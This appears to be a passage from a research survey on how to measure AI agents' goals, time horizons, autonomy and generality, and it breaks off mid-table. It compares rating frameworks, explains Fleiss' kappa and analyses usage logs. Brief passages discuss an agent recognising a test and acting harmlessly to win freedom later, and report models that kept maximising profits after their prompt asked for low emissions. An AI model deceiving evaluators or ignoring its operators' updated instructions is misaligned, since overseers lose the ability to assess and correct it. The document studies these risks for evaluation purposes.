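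Studies also disagree about how consistently models discount the future. *EconEvals* scored how well a single interest rate fitted each model's choices, and newer models generally scored higher, with GPT-5 reaching 0.98 out of 1. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out, as human discounting tends to, but its main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't fit any normal pattern of discounting.

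Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show how far a goal reaches. A discount rate describes how quickly the weight on outcomes falls with delay, but a goal that ends on Friday gives them full weight until Friday and none afterwards. The choices also may not reflect the agent's own goal. A model that takes $100 now for a user may do so because the user could invest it.

### Until Friday or for ever

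Suppose an agent runs a water pump, and assessors want to know whether its goal is to pump as much water as possible by Friday or to pump as much as possible indefinitely. They test it in a simulation from Monday to Friday. Each day it can run the pump at full or half speed, and neither choice affects anything after Friday. Running at full speed every day is best under both goals, so the test can't show which one the agent has.

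The value of an action a under the endless goal is

V_endless(a) = V_Friday(a) + L(a),

where L(a) is the value of everything that happens later. If L(a) is the same for every action, the two goals always rank the actions in the same order. Repeating the test a thousand times won't help, because every result is equally likely under both. An assessor who began by thinking the two goals equally probable should still think so at the end.

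As with the two agents that watered the orchard, the assessors need a choice on which the goals disagree. On Thursday, the pump starts to squeak:

| Choice | Litres pumped by Friday | Litres pumped in the following month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running at full speed | 1,000 | 0, because the pump breaks |
| Stop for an hour to oil it | 900 | 15,000 |

An agent whose goal ends on Friday has reason to run the pump until it breaks, while an agent whose goal has no end date has reason to oil it. The assessors can stop the test on Thursday evening, as soon as the agent has chosen. But the agent has to believe that there will be a next month, so the test won't work in a simulation that the agent expects to end on Friday.

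Assessors could estimate how far the goal reaches by moving the later benefit further away. They would also have to vary the benefit's size to tell impatience from an end date. If an agent discounts at 10% a year, compounded continuously, a benefit ten years away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so tripling it outweighs the delay. If the goal ends on Friday, no amount of water next year will change the choice. However, this method can only establish a minimum. If an agent gives up water now for a benefit in fifty years, its goal reaches at least fifty years ahead, but it might end the year after that.

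Goal breadth raises the same problem. Tests inside one orchard can't distinguish "keep these trees healthy" from "keep all trees healthy" unless the agent can help its own trees in ways that harm a neighbour's.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for a different pair of goals. An agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a maze blocked by a locked door. It picked up the key every time, which could mean that its only goal was to reach the exit or that it also had a goal of collecting keys. When the researchers removed the door, the agent picked up the useless key in only 17% of runs. It had mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the exit, but it was still drawn to the key, since three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.

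The closest existing test of time horizon comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. An assessor could easily have mistaken its choices for a preference about the future. Because the prompt stated the deadline, the test measured whether models could act on a known horizon. Assessors would have to leave the deadline out to discover an unknown one.

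They should still run the version with a stated goal first, to check the agent's ability. *EconEvals* does this by specifying an interest rate in the prompt and having the model choose accordingly. If an agent that knows its goal ends on Friday still oils the pump, it may have misunderstood the trade-off, or learned in training that good operators oil squeaking pumps. In either case, the same choice in the main test would be weak evidence about its goal.

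Deception is harder to rule out. An agent with an endless goal might recognise the test and let the pump break if looking harmless would win it more freedom later. Arghal and colleagues note more generally that a system with the wrong goals may behave well whenever that is useful. They also cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design an agent's environments can, in principle, identify its goal. The proof assumes the agent pursues its goal perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, which Arghal and colleagues think is unlikely for language models.

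The researchers therefore also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, which recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the agent's planned moves. This kind of evidence may be harder for an agent to fake, but these plans covered only the next few squares, far less than a goal that spans fifty years.

### Goals in prompts and goals from training

Anyone can read a goal that is written in a prompt. "Keep the trees bearing until the tenth harvest" specifies both the goal's breadth (the trees) and its time horizon (the tenth harvest). Some prompts, such as "maximise profits", leave the reach open, but a reader can at least see that the end date is missing.

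The prompt contains only the assigned goal, though, and the agent may be pursuing another. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents maximised profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits despite the new prompt.

A disposition that a model learned in training isn't written down, so researchers have to infer its scope from the model's behaviour or internals. Everitt and colleagues and Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts, and both groups recommend studying learned goals too. Learned and prompted goals can interfere with each other. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to finish promptly and answer briefly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times.

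To study a learned disposition, assessors could repeat the pump test across many tasks and prompts that mention no end date. A preference that persisted throughout would probably come from training, while one that changed with the wording would depend more on the prompt. The existing evidence is mixed. In *EconEvals*, adding any of 36 names for the user had no significant effect on the implied interest rate, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation. But *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A developer can therefore use the prompt to influence how far ahead an agent looks, but including an end date doesn't guarantee that a learned disposition will end then.

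## Scoring agents by hand under each framework

A test like the one with the squeaking pump requires someone to design the cases and operate the agent. Ratings are quicker to make, and most published scores come from them. A rating's value depends on what evidence the raters had and whether another rater would have chosen the same level.

### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give complete agentic profiles for four systems.

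| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

Each profile comes with a paragraph of reasons that describes what the system is built to do and what people still have to do for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report no tests and no second set of ratings. They suggest plan length as a proxy for goal complexity but don't cite a plan length for any of the four systems. Both language models are several generations old, so the profiles are now more useful as examples of the method than as descriptions of current agents.

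The autonomy scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. An agent at A.1 can do a single task by itself, and one at A.2 can do a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

Because these levels count tasks, they partly measure breadth of capability as well as autonomy. Read literally, they would put AlphaGo at A.1, since it only plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3 because it chooses its moves without oversight but needs people to start and end games and to handle technical problems. They seem to treat the parts of a Go match as separate tasks. They also count ChatGPT-3.5's need for a person to start each task against its autonomy, but they put Waymo at A.4 even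 though a passenger has to request each ride.

Waymo's car and Claude both score GC.4, the level for agents that break a goal into many subgoals and balance them. The car scores this high because it plans a route, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Claude gets the same score because it reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5, coordinates several objectives and carries out longer sequences of actions.

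The reasons for the car's score fit the part of the definition about balancing. They fit the part about breaking a goal down only if the car itself divided driving into those subgoals. If engineers did it when they designed the car, the car only manages the parts. The reasons for Claude's score are partly a comparison with a weaker model and partly the length of Claude's action sequences, which the definition doesn't mention.

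The shared score of GC.4 means only that both systems can handle a goal whose parts affect one another, so it is a poor measure of how long their tasks are. A taxi ride across a city usually takes less than an hour, and the car does much the same work on the next ride. Claude might spend a few minutes filling in a form or much longer writing a program, and the two tasks may have nothing in common.

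Time enters goal complexity indirectly, through memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that adding memory to a model raises its goal complexity because the agent can sustain a series of actions over time. They call agentic profiles dynamic because a developer who gives an agent lasting memory may have to score it again.

### Entry tests for the AI Agent Index

The table shows the entry tests that Staufer and colleagues used for their index, one for each of their four dimensions.

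| Dimension | What an agent needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It does most of its work alone, though it may need a person for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | It accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself |
| Environmental interaction | It has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there, and can choose its own tools |
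| Generality | It handles underspecified instructions, adapts to new tasks and is versatile across related ones |

Two raters are likely to agree on whether an agent has write access and whether it meets the three-tool-call test. They could easily disagree on generality, because that test doesn't specify how many related tasks make an agent versatile. Long-term planning is also part of the goal complexity criterion, but the practical test doesn't measure time, since an agent can make three tool calls in a few seconds.

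Candidates also had to meet one of three criteria for impact, such as having a developer valued at $1 billion or more. They also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. The general-purpose requirement is a second, stricter test of breadth. An agent that does many kinds of legal work might count as versatile across related tasks, but the index excludes agents confined to one domain. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for programming, but the index includes it because it can do general work by writing code.

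Searches with language models produced 95 candidate agents, of which 30 met all the requirements at the end of 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each one, or 1,350 in total, on subjects from price to safety testing. Each researcher took certain categories of fields, so that the same person would answer a given question for all 30 agents.

The annotators used public documents, websites and demonstrations. They opened accounts to look at the products where they could, but ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation rather than the code. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and GPT-5.2 searched the web for possible errors. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Just under a quarter replied in some form, and only four made substantive comments.

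The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, and settled them by discussion. This low rate doesn't show that two people working independently would have written the same answers, because somebody who checks a completed entry may accept an answer they wouldn't have chosen. Many fields also record plain facts, such as a developer's name, and 227 record only that no information was found. If 20 of the 37 discrepancies had concerned the level of autonomy, the annotators would have disagreed on that question for two-thirds of the agents, and the overall rate would still be 2.7%.

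### Autonomy as the user's role

The annotators scored the autonomy field using the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by what its user still has to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, while the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
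| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
| L5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but works through calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy, and more than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy.

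The irrigation agent and the office assistant would both be at L5 if their users could only watch or switch them off. A rater therefore can't tell from the level alone whether an agent runs for ten years or ten minutes. The longer descriptions of the levels make this less clear, because they describe L3 agents as working over extended time horizons and L5 agents as working over long ones. A rater who treated that as a requirement couldn't place the office assistant at L5, even though its user has no more control than the irrigation agent's.

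Staufer and colleagues set their threshold for including an agent at A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they treat as equivalent to L2. L3 seems closer, because an agent at A.3 does most of the work alone, whereas an L2 agent shares it with the user.

Most of the products in the index also cover several levels. Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4, depending on its settings. HubSpot's business agents are at L1 to L3 while a customer is setting them up and at L5 once they run automatically. A range describes such products better than a single number, but a range of L1 to L4 rules out only one of the five levels. The field, "Autonomy level and planning depth", is also hard to score because it combines two properties that can differ, since an agent can plan many steps ahead and still ask permission for each one.

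To replace such judgements with a test, Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a success rate the agent has to reach.
2. Run the agent without help. If it reaches that rate, it is at L5.
3. If it doesn't, repeat the tasks with a person who can approve or reject actions, as at L4.
4. Keep increasing the person's involvement until the agent succeeds, and use the record of that involvement to decide its level.

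This would usefully show how much help an agent needs. But the result would depend on the agent's capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. The same agent could be at L5 on easy tasks and L3 on hard ones without any change to its design.

### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored agents more cheaply by reading their orchestration code, the software that passes text between the model, its tools and its users. Nobody has to run the agent, so it can't cause harm during the assessment. They tested the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

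Cihon and colleagues scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy, using settings that a reader can find in the code:

- **Actions:** can the agent only talk, use prepared tools, or run any code it writes?
- **Environment:** does it run inside a container, which keeps it from directly changing the computer it runs on?
- **Orchestration:** is the order of steps fixed, flexible up to a maximum number of rounds, or unlimited?
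- **Human in the loop:** does it consult a person always, only about when to stop, or never?
- **Observability:** can users see what it is doing, are there only logs, or is there no record?

The maximum number of rounds comes closest to run time on this list, but it is a poor substitute because fifty rounds may take a minute, or a week if the agent has to wait for replies. If the code sets no maximum, the agent might run for years or stop after its first answer.

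Three researchers scored all ten applications and then agreed on a final score for each attribute. They describe their agreement across all the attributes as substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. Seven of the ten applications never consulted a person while running, and eight could run arbitrary code.

### Fleiss' kappa

Raters sometimes agree by luck, especially if nearly everything they look at deserves the same label. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for any fixed number of raters, corrects for this:

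κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the observed agreement, which is the share of rater pairs, across all agents, that chose the same label for an agent. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares. The shares are squared because two raters who pick labels at random in those proportions will both pick a label with share p in p² of cases. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often.

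Suppose three raters label each of ten agents "high" or "low". All three label eight of the agents "high". For each of the other two, two raters say "high" and one says "low".

- Each of the eight unanimous agents has three agreeing pairs out of three, and each of the other two has one out of three. Altogether, 26 of 30 pairs agree, so P = 0.867.
- The raters chose "high" 28 times out of 30 and "low" twice, so Pₑ = (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876.
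- κ = (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) ≈ −0.07.

The raters agreed 87% of the time, yet κ is slightly below zero. In a more varied second group, the raters might unanimously call four agents "high" and four "low", and split two to one over the last two, once in each direction. Again 26 of 30 pairs would agree, but each label would have half of the ratings, so Pₑ would fall to 0.5 and κ would rise to 0.73.

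The raters disagreed about two agents in ten both times, so the first result doesn't mean they were careless. But because they never agreed that any agent in the first group was "low", their ratings of that group give no evidence that they can tell the two kinds of agent apart.

This matters for Cihon and colleagues' results because their kappa for actions was only 0.30. The table shows the distribution of the final scores, and its last column gives the raw agreement that each kappa would imply if the individual ratings had the same distribution.

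| Attribute | Applications at lower, middle and higher autonomy | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 | about 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 | about 84% |
| Environment | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 | about 82% |
| Observability | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 | about 74% |
| Actions | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 | about 78% |

By this estimate, the raters agreed on actions nearly as often as on orchestration. Kappa is much lower for actions mainly because eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level. A more varied sample would better show whether people can score actions reliably from code.

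Cihon and colleagues also describe difficulties in scoring. Developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't reveal, and logs that help a programmer may be useless to an ordinary user. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Feng and colleagues add that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact in practice.

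High agreement wouldn't make the scores correct, either. Three people who rely on the same misleading setting will all make the same mistake.

Reading the code is least useful for questions about goals. Cihon and colleagues left the specificity of goals out of their scoring because it depends on the model and on how people use the application. For example, the irrigation agent's owner could install it and then type in the instruction to keep the trees bearing until the tenth harvest. The orchestration code would be the same if the owner asked only for moist soil today.

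### The two agents under five frameworks

The scores assume that the irrigation agent opens the valves itself and keeps a log of past seasons. They also assume that the office assistant can send emails, make bookings and pay for them, but forgets everything between requests, and that neither agent asks for approval. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Shavit and colleagues define numbered levels, so the table uses low, medium and high for their dimensions. Bent uses threshold, intermediate and advanced.

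| Framework | Dimension | Irrigation agent | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | High | High |
| | Directness of impact | High | High |
| | Goal-directedness | High | Medium |
| | Long-term planning | High | Low |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity | Medium | Medium |
| | Environmental complexity | Medium | Medium |
| | Adaptability | Medium | Medium |
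| | Independent execution | High | High |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 |
| | Efficacy | E.3 | E.3 |
| | Goal complexity | GC.2 to GC.4 | GC.4 |
| | Generality | G.1 | G.3 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Autonomy | Pass | Pass |
| | Goal complexity | Pass | Pass |
| | Environmental interaction | Pass | Pass |
| | Generality | Fail | Pass |
| Bent | Environmental interaction | Threshold | Intermediate |
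| | Learning and adaptation | Threshold | Threshold |
| | Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| | Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate |
| | Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Threshold |

Other raters could defend different scores, and the reasons for some of these show where the frameworks leave room for judgement.

Under Chan and colleagues' framework, the two agents differ most clearly in long-term planning. The irrigation agent can give up water this spring for the sake of a harvest years away, while the assistant's plans end within ten minutes. The assistant's decisions do depend on one another, as when the price of Maria's train limits what is left for her hotel, so a rater who stressed that half of the definition might raise its score to medium. The agents also differ in goal-directedness. The irrigation agent always pursues the same measurable result, while the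 assistant gets a new objective with each request, and some objectives, such as summarising a contract well, are hard to quantify.

The two agents get identical scores under Shavit and colleagues' framework, for opposite reasons. Both have medium goal complexity, because the irrigation agent has one fairly hard goal, keeping an orchard productive for ten years, while the assistant can achieve many goals, most of them fairly easy. Their environmental complexity scores also match, because the irrigation agent has a long time horizon in one orchard and the assistant has a short one across many kinds of software.

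Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, the irrigation agent's goal complexity could be anywhere from GC.2 to GC.4. GC.2 seems to fit because, like AlphaGo, the agent pursues a single goal through a complicated series of actions. But it also has to balance this year's fruit against the trees' long-term health, and a rater could justify GC.4 because Waymo's car got that score for balancing safety, speed and comfort. The irrigation agent's efficacy is E.3 because it makes small changes to a physical environment. The other agent being scored is also E.3 because, like Claude, it has more influence but in a mostly mediated environment.

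Generality separates them much more clearly, although even G.1 requires the irrigation agent to have "mastered" its one task. Lassiter and Bent point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define mastery. They suggest borrowing a standard from research on human learning, where a learner must reach a set accuracy a set number of times. Without such a standard, nobody can say whether an agent that loses a fifth of its trees has mastered watering.

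The AI Agent Index would include the office assistant, if it met the other conditions, and exclude the irrigation agent. The irrigation agent easily makes three tool calls, since it reads the soil sensors, checks the forecast and opens a valve. It also passes the test for environmental interaction if its valve controller counts as a computer. But it has only one narrow function, and doing that job for ten years doesn't count toward any of the four tests.

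Each agent scores higher than the other on some of Bent's dimensions. The assistant scores higher in environmental interaction because it can choose among many tools, and in goal-directed behaviour because it coordinates goals from different domains, such as travel and budgets. The irrigation agent scores higher in temporal coherence because it remembers past seasons. If it used the records of earlier droughts to plan several years ahead, a rater might call it advanced on that dimension. Without such planning, its profile is almost the same as the one Bent gives a robot vacuum cleaner, which is also intermediate in temporal coherence and autonomy and at the threshold level in environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour.

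The assistant might not count as an agent under Bent's minimum standard, which requires a record of the current state to persist "between interactions". The assistant keeps such a record between tool calls but deletes it when the request is finished, so it meets the standard only if an interaction means a tool call rather than a user's request.

### Where time and breadth end up

| Framework | Where time counts | Where breadth of capability counts | What separates the two agents |
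|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | No dimension | Mainly time |
| Shavit and colleagues | Environmental complexity | Goal complexity and environmental complexity | Nothing, with the scores above |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, through memory | Generality, and the wording of the autonomy levels | Mainly breadth |
| Staufer and colleagues | The description of goal complexity, but not its practical test | Generality, and the general-purpose requirement | Breadth |
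| Bent | Temporal coherence, through memory | Goal-directed behaviour, and learning and adaptation | Memory and breadth |

Of the five frameworks, only Bent's separates the agents both by something related to time and by breadth. Raji and Bashir compared the attributes that many authors use to describe agents. They found temporal coherence only in Bent's work and likewise connect it with memory. But a system can remember a great deal without having a long-term goal, as the robot vacuum cleaner does.

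Lassiter and Bent move further from calendar time by describing temporal coherence as staying logically consistent in memory, context and intent. The measures they list track how far a system's internal state drifts from a reference state at each processing step. Such measures count steps, so they can't distinguish a day from a decade. Lassiter and Bent also call for new benchmarks for memory and awareness of the current state, so for now this score depends largely on a rater's reading of the system.

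To see how much each score depends on the goal, suppose the irrigation agent's owner replaces "keep the trees bearing until the tenth harvest" with "keep the soil moist each day" but leaves the equipment, the log and the ten-year run time unchanged. The agent's long-term planning score under Chan and colleagues' framework should fall if it stops making sacrifices for later years. Its goal complexity under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework might fall to GC.1 or GC.2, because it has less to balance. Environmental complexity under Shavit and colleagues' framework might also fall if the rater takes the time horizon from the goal rather than the run time. The Index's four answers would stay the same, and Bent's rating for temporal coherence would too, as long as the agent kept its log.

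The owner could instead ask the agent to care for every orchard in the valley and connect it to all their valves. Its goal would be much broader, but it would still only water trees, so its generality would stay at G.1 and it would still fail the Index's generality test. Goal complexity might rise if the orchards had to share a limited supply of water, but not if each had plenty.

### Adding up the levels

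A single total would make agents easier to rank, but very different agents could get the same or similar totals. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, AlphaGo would get 7 points (3 + 1 + 2 + 1), ChatGPT-3.5 would get 10, Claude 13 and Waymo's car 14. If a rater chose GC.2 for the irrigation agent, it would tie with ChatGPT-3.5 at 10, although ChatGPT-3.5 can only talk to people and the irrigation agent has controlled real valves for ten years. If the rater chose GC.4 instead, the irrigation agent would get 12, only one point fewer than the office assistant, and the two would look very similar.

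The order of the totals also depends on how the levels are numbered. Because the scales are ordinal, numbering the six levels of generality 0, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10 would be as correct as numbering them 0 to 5. Claude's generality would then count as 5, raising its total to 15, while the car's would still count as 2, leaving its total at 14. Claude would overtake the car even though both systems were still assigned the same levels.

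Combining dimensions can work when they have real units. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of body mass index, which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use 25 and 30 as the thresholds for "overweight" and "obese". The index still loses some information, since a person who is 1.60 metres tall and weighs 64 kilograms has the same index as one who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 81. But anyone can check the measurements, and a kilogram is the same amount at any weight, whereas a level of generality has no such unit.

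Engin and Hand accept that regulators need categories, but they recommend keeping the underlying dimensions visible so that people with different concerns can set their own thresholds and adjust them as systems change. For the two invented agents, an office manager might require at least G.3, while a safety inspector might want to look at any agent that runs for more than a month without a person checking it. The inspector would need to record run time separately, because none of the five frameworks reports it.

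Some comparisons don't require a total score. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions and higher on three, so it is more agentic regardless of how the dimensions are weighted. By the same reasoning, Claude and Waymo's car are both more agentic than AlphaGo. The other three pairs among the four systems can't be ranked this way. For example, the car is ahead of Claude in autonomy and efficacy but behind in generality. Similarly, the irrigation agent is ahead of the office assistant in autonomy but behind in generality.

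## What usage records of deployed agents can measure

The scores in the previous section came from descriptions of agents. With usage records, researchers can count some things instead of judging them, because the software that runs an agent can log every tool call and when it happened. Several large studies in 2026 used such records but still needed language models to classify what the agents were doing. Many of their percentages therefore depend on both logged facts and a model's judgement.

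### The tools that developers publish

Stein, whose division of tools into perception, reasoning and action was discussed under directness of impact, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package the tools in programs called MCP servers, which average about nine tools each in this collection. For example, a server for working with files might have one tool for reading them and another for editing them.

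The servers came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The first search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified as documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers.

Claude then classified each tool from its name, description and inputs, along with a summary of its server. It assigned each tool one category, such as perception for searching a database, reasoning for calculating, or action for running code or making a phone call. It also labelled each server general-purpose or narrow-purpose, and every tool on the server received that label. A general-purpose server gives an agent an open environment, such as a web browser or a computer's whole file system. A narrow-purpose server gives access to something specific, such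 as one company's payment service.

Stein estimated usage from monthly download figures, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Over the 16 months, action tools, which change things rather than only read or analyse them, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. Among published tools, only 36% are action tools and only 14% are general-purpose. The two trends are connected, because 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act, such as those that control a browser.

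### Why raters agreed less about generality

Stein tested Claude's labels by having people with graduate degrees in machine learning label 100 items each without seeing Claude's answers. The 14 people who labeled direct impact agreed with Claude 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.7. The six who labeled generality agreed with Claude 72% of the time, and kappa was only 0.3.

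Part of the gap in kappa comes from how common each label is. An agreement of 81% and a kappa of 0.7 imply that raters would agree about 37% of the time by chance. For generality, the same calculation gives 60%, because there are only two labels and most servers are narrow-purpose. Even so, the raters could have reached a kappa of 0.7 by agreeing 88% of the time, and their agreement was well below that. The calculation is rough, because Stein describes kappa in one place as agreement with Claude and in another as agreement among the human raters.

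The rest of the gap probably arises because the openness of an environment is a matter of degree, and so is harder to judge than whether a tool acts on the world. A tool called "send email" clearly does act on the world, but a tool that can reach every file on one company's shared drive could reasonably be labeled open or closed. Stein's instructions to Claude also influence the doubtful cases. They include a worked example of a server with almost no documentation, where the model answer labels the environment as open while noting that its range is unclear.

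The rise in action tools is therefore better supported than the rise in general-purpose tools, because it is larger (38 percentage points rather than nine) and depends on labels that people reproduce more reliably. The 13 most popular servers account for 79% of downloads on NPM, one of the two sites that supplied the download figures, so a wrong label on one or two of them could produce or hide a nine-point change.

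Even a correct generality label only describes what an agent can reach, so it is a weak proxy for capability breadth. An agent with a browser can open any website, but it may fail at most of what people do there. The action label is a better proxy for directness of impact, though it doesn't show whether somebody has to approve each call.

Stein's payment labels come closer to recording whether a human has to complete the agent's action. They separate servers that only create a payment link, which somebody still has to use, from servers that carry out the payment. The number of servers that can carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. People agreed with Claude on these labels 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

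### Downloads and uses

A download shows that somebody installed a server. That person may never use it, or an agent may call it a thousand times a day. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time, while someone who uses a server over the internet doesn't need to download it.

Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a file server has nine tools that read files and one that deletes them. Each download adds nine perception tools and one action tool to the total, even if the agent only deletes files. The growth in action tools could therefore come partly from changes in which servers people install rather than in what their agents do with them.

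Stein partly checked the download data against Smithery's own count of how often people use servers. Computing tools made up about 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so the downloads overrepresent programmers somewhat. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what businesses use every day.

### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it could measure use directly in its February 2026 study. It timed each turn from when Claude started work until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

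Turn length increased smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. That is plausible, but turn length also depends on the difficulty of the tasks, the speed of the product and who is using it. The study can't separate these influences.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from outside the company, based on almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. In both studies, nearly all turns are short and a very small share last most of an hour. The exact numbers are hard to compare because the *SWE-chat* data come from only 589 early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the logging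 tool.

A turn can be much shorter than the time an agent spends pursuing a goal. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) follows agents through whole pull requests, proposed changes to a project's code that someone reviews before accepting. A reviewer's comment can start the agent on a new run. When developers intervened, the median was two such rounds. If an agent works for 20 minutes, waits three days for a comment and works another ten minutes, its longest run is 20 minutes, although it has been pursuing the same change for three days.

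In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured run time per user for Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. They added up the active time of all the turns a person started in a day. They counted gaps of up to 30 minutes as active time but removed longer ones, which often meant that the agent was paused or waiting for the user. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours.

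At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees had about 71 hours of agent work in a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes the hours of every agent running at the same time, so 71 hours could mean about three agents working around the clock or 142 separate half-hour turns. Total run time is therefore a good way to measure how much work people delegate, but not how long any one agent keeps going.

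Under these rules, the irrigation agent would barely show up in either study. If it worked for one minute each morning, Anthropic's method would record 3,650 one-minute turns over the ten years, and the Codex method would record a total of about 61 hours. If a timer started each round, both studies would probably leave the agent out, because they cover interactive use and Johnston and colleagues explicitly exclude turns run from batch scripts. Agents that run unattended for years are therefore especially unlikely to appear in these figures.

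### When people step in

Logs of Claude Code's permission settings provide evidence about directness of impact. By default, the program asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

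Anthropic interprets this as experienced users checking fewer actions in advance but watching the work more actively. This may be effective oversight, but it makes the agent's impact more direct in Chan and colleagues' sense. A user who interrupts the agent, instead of approving each action, may stop it only after it has already deleted something.

Anthropic examined tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models, and had Claude estimate from the text around each call whether a human was involved. Anthropic found some involvement in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

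When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. Both percentages are therefore upper limits. The difference between them would disappear only if Claude had made this mistake in about 20 more of every 100 calls on simple tasks than on complex ones.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

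| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
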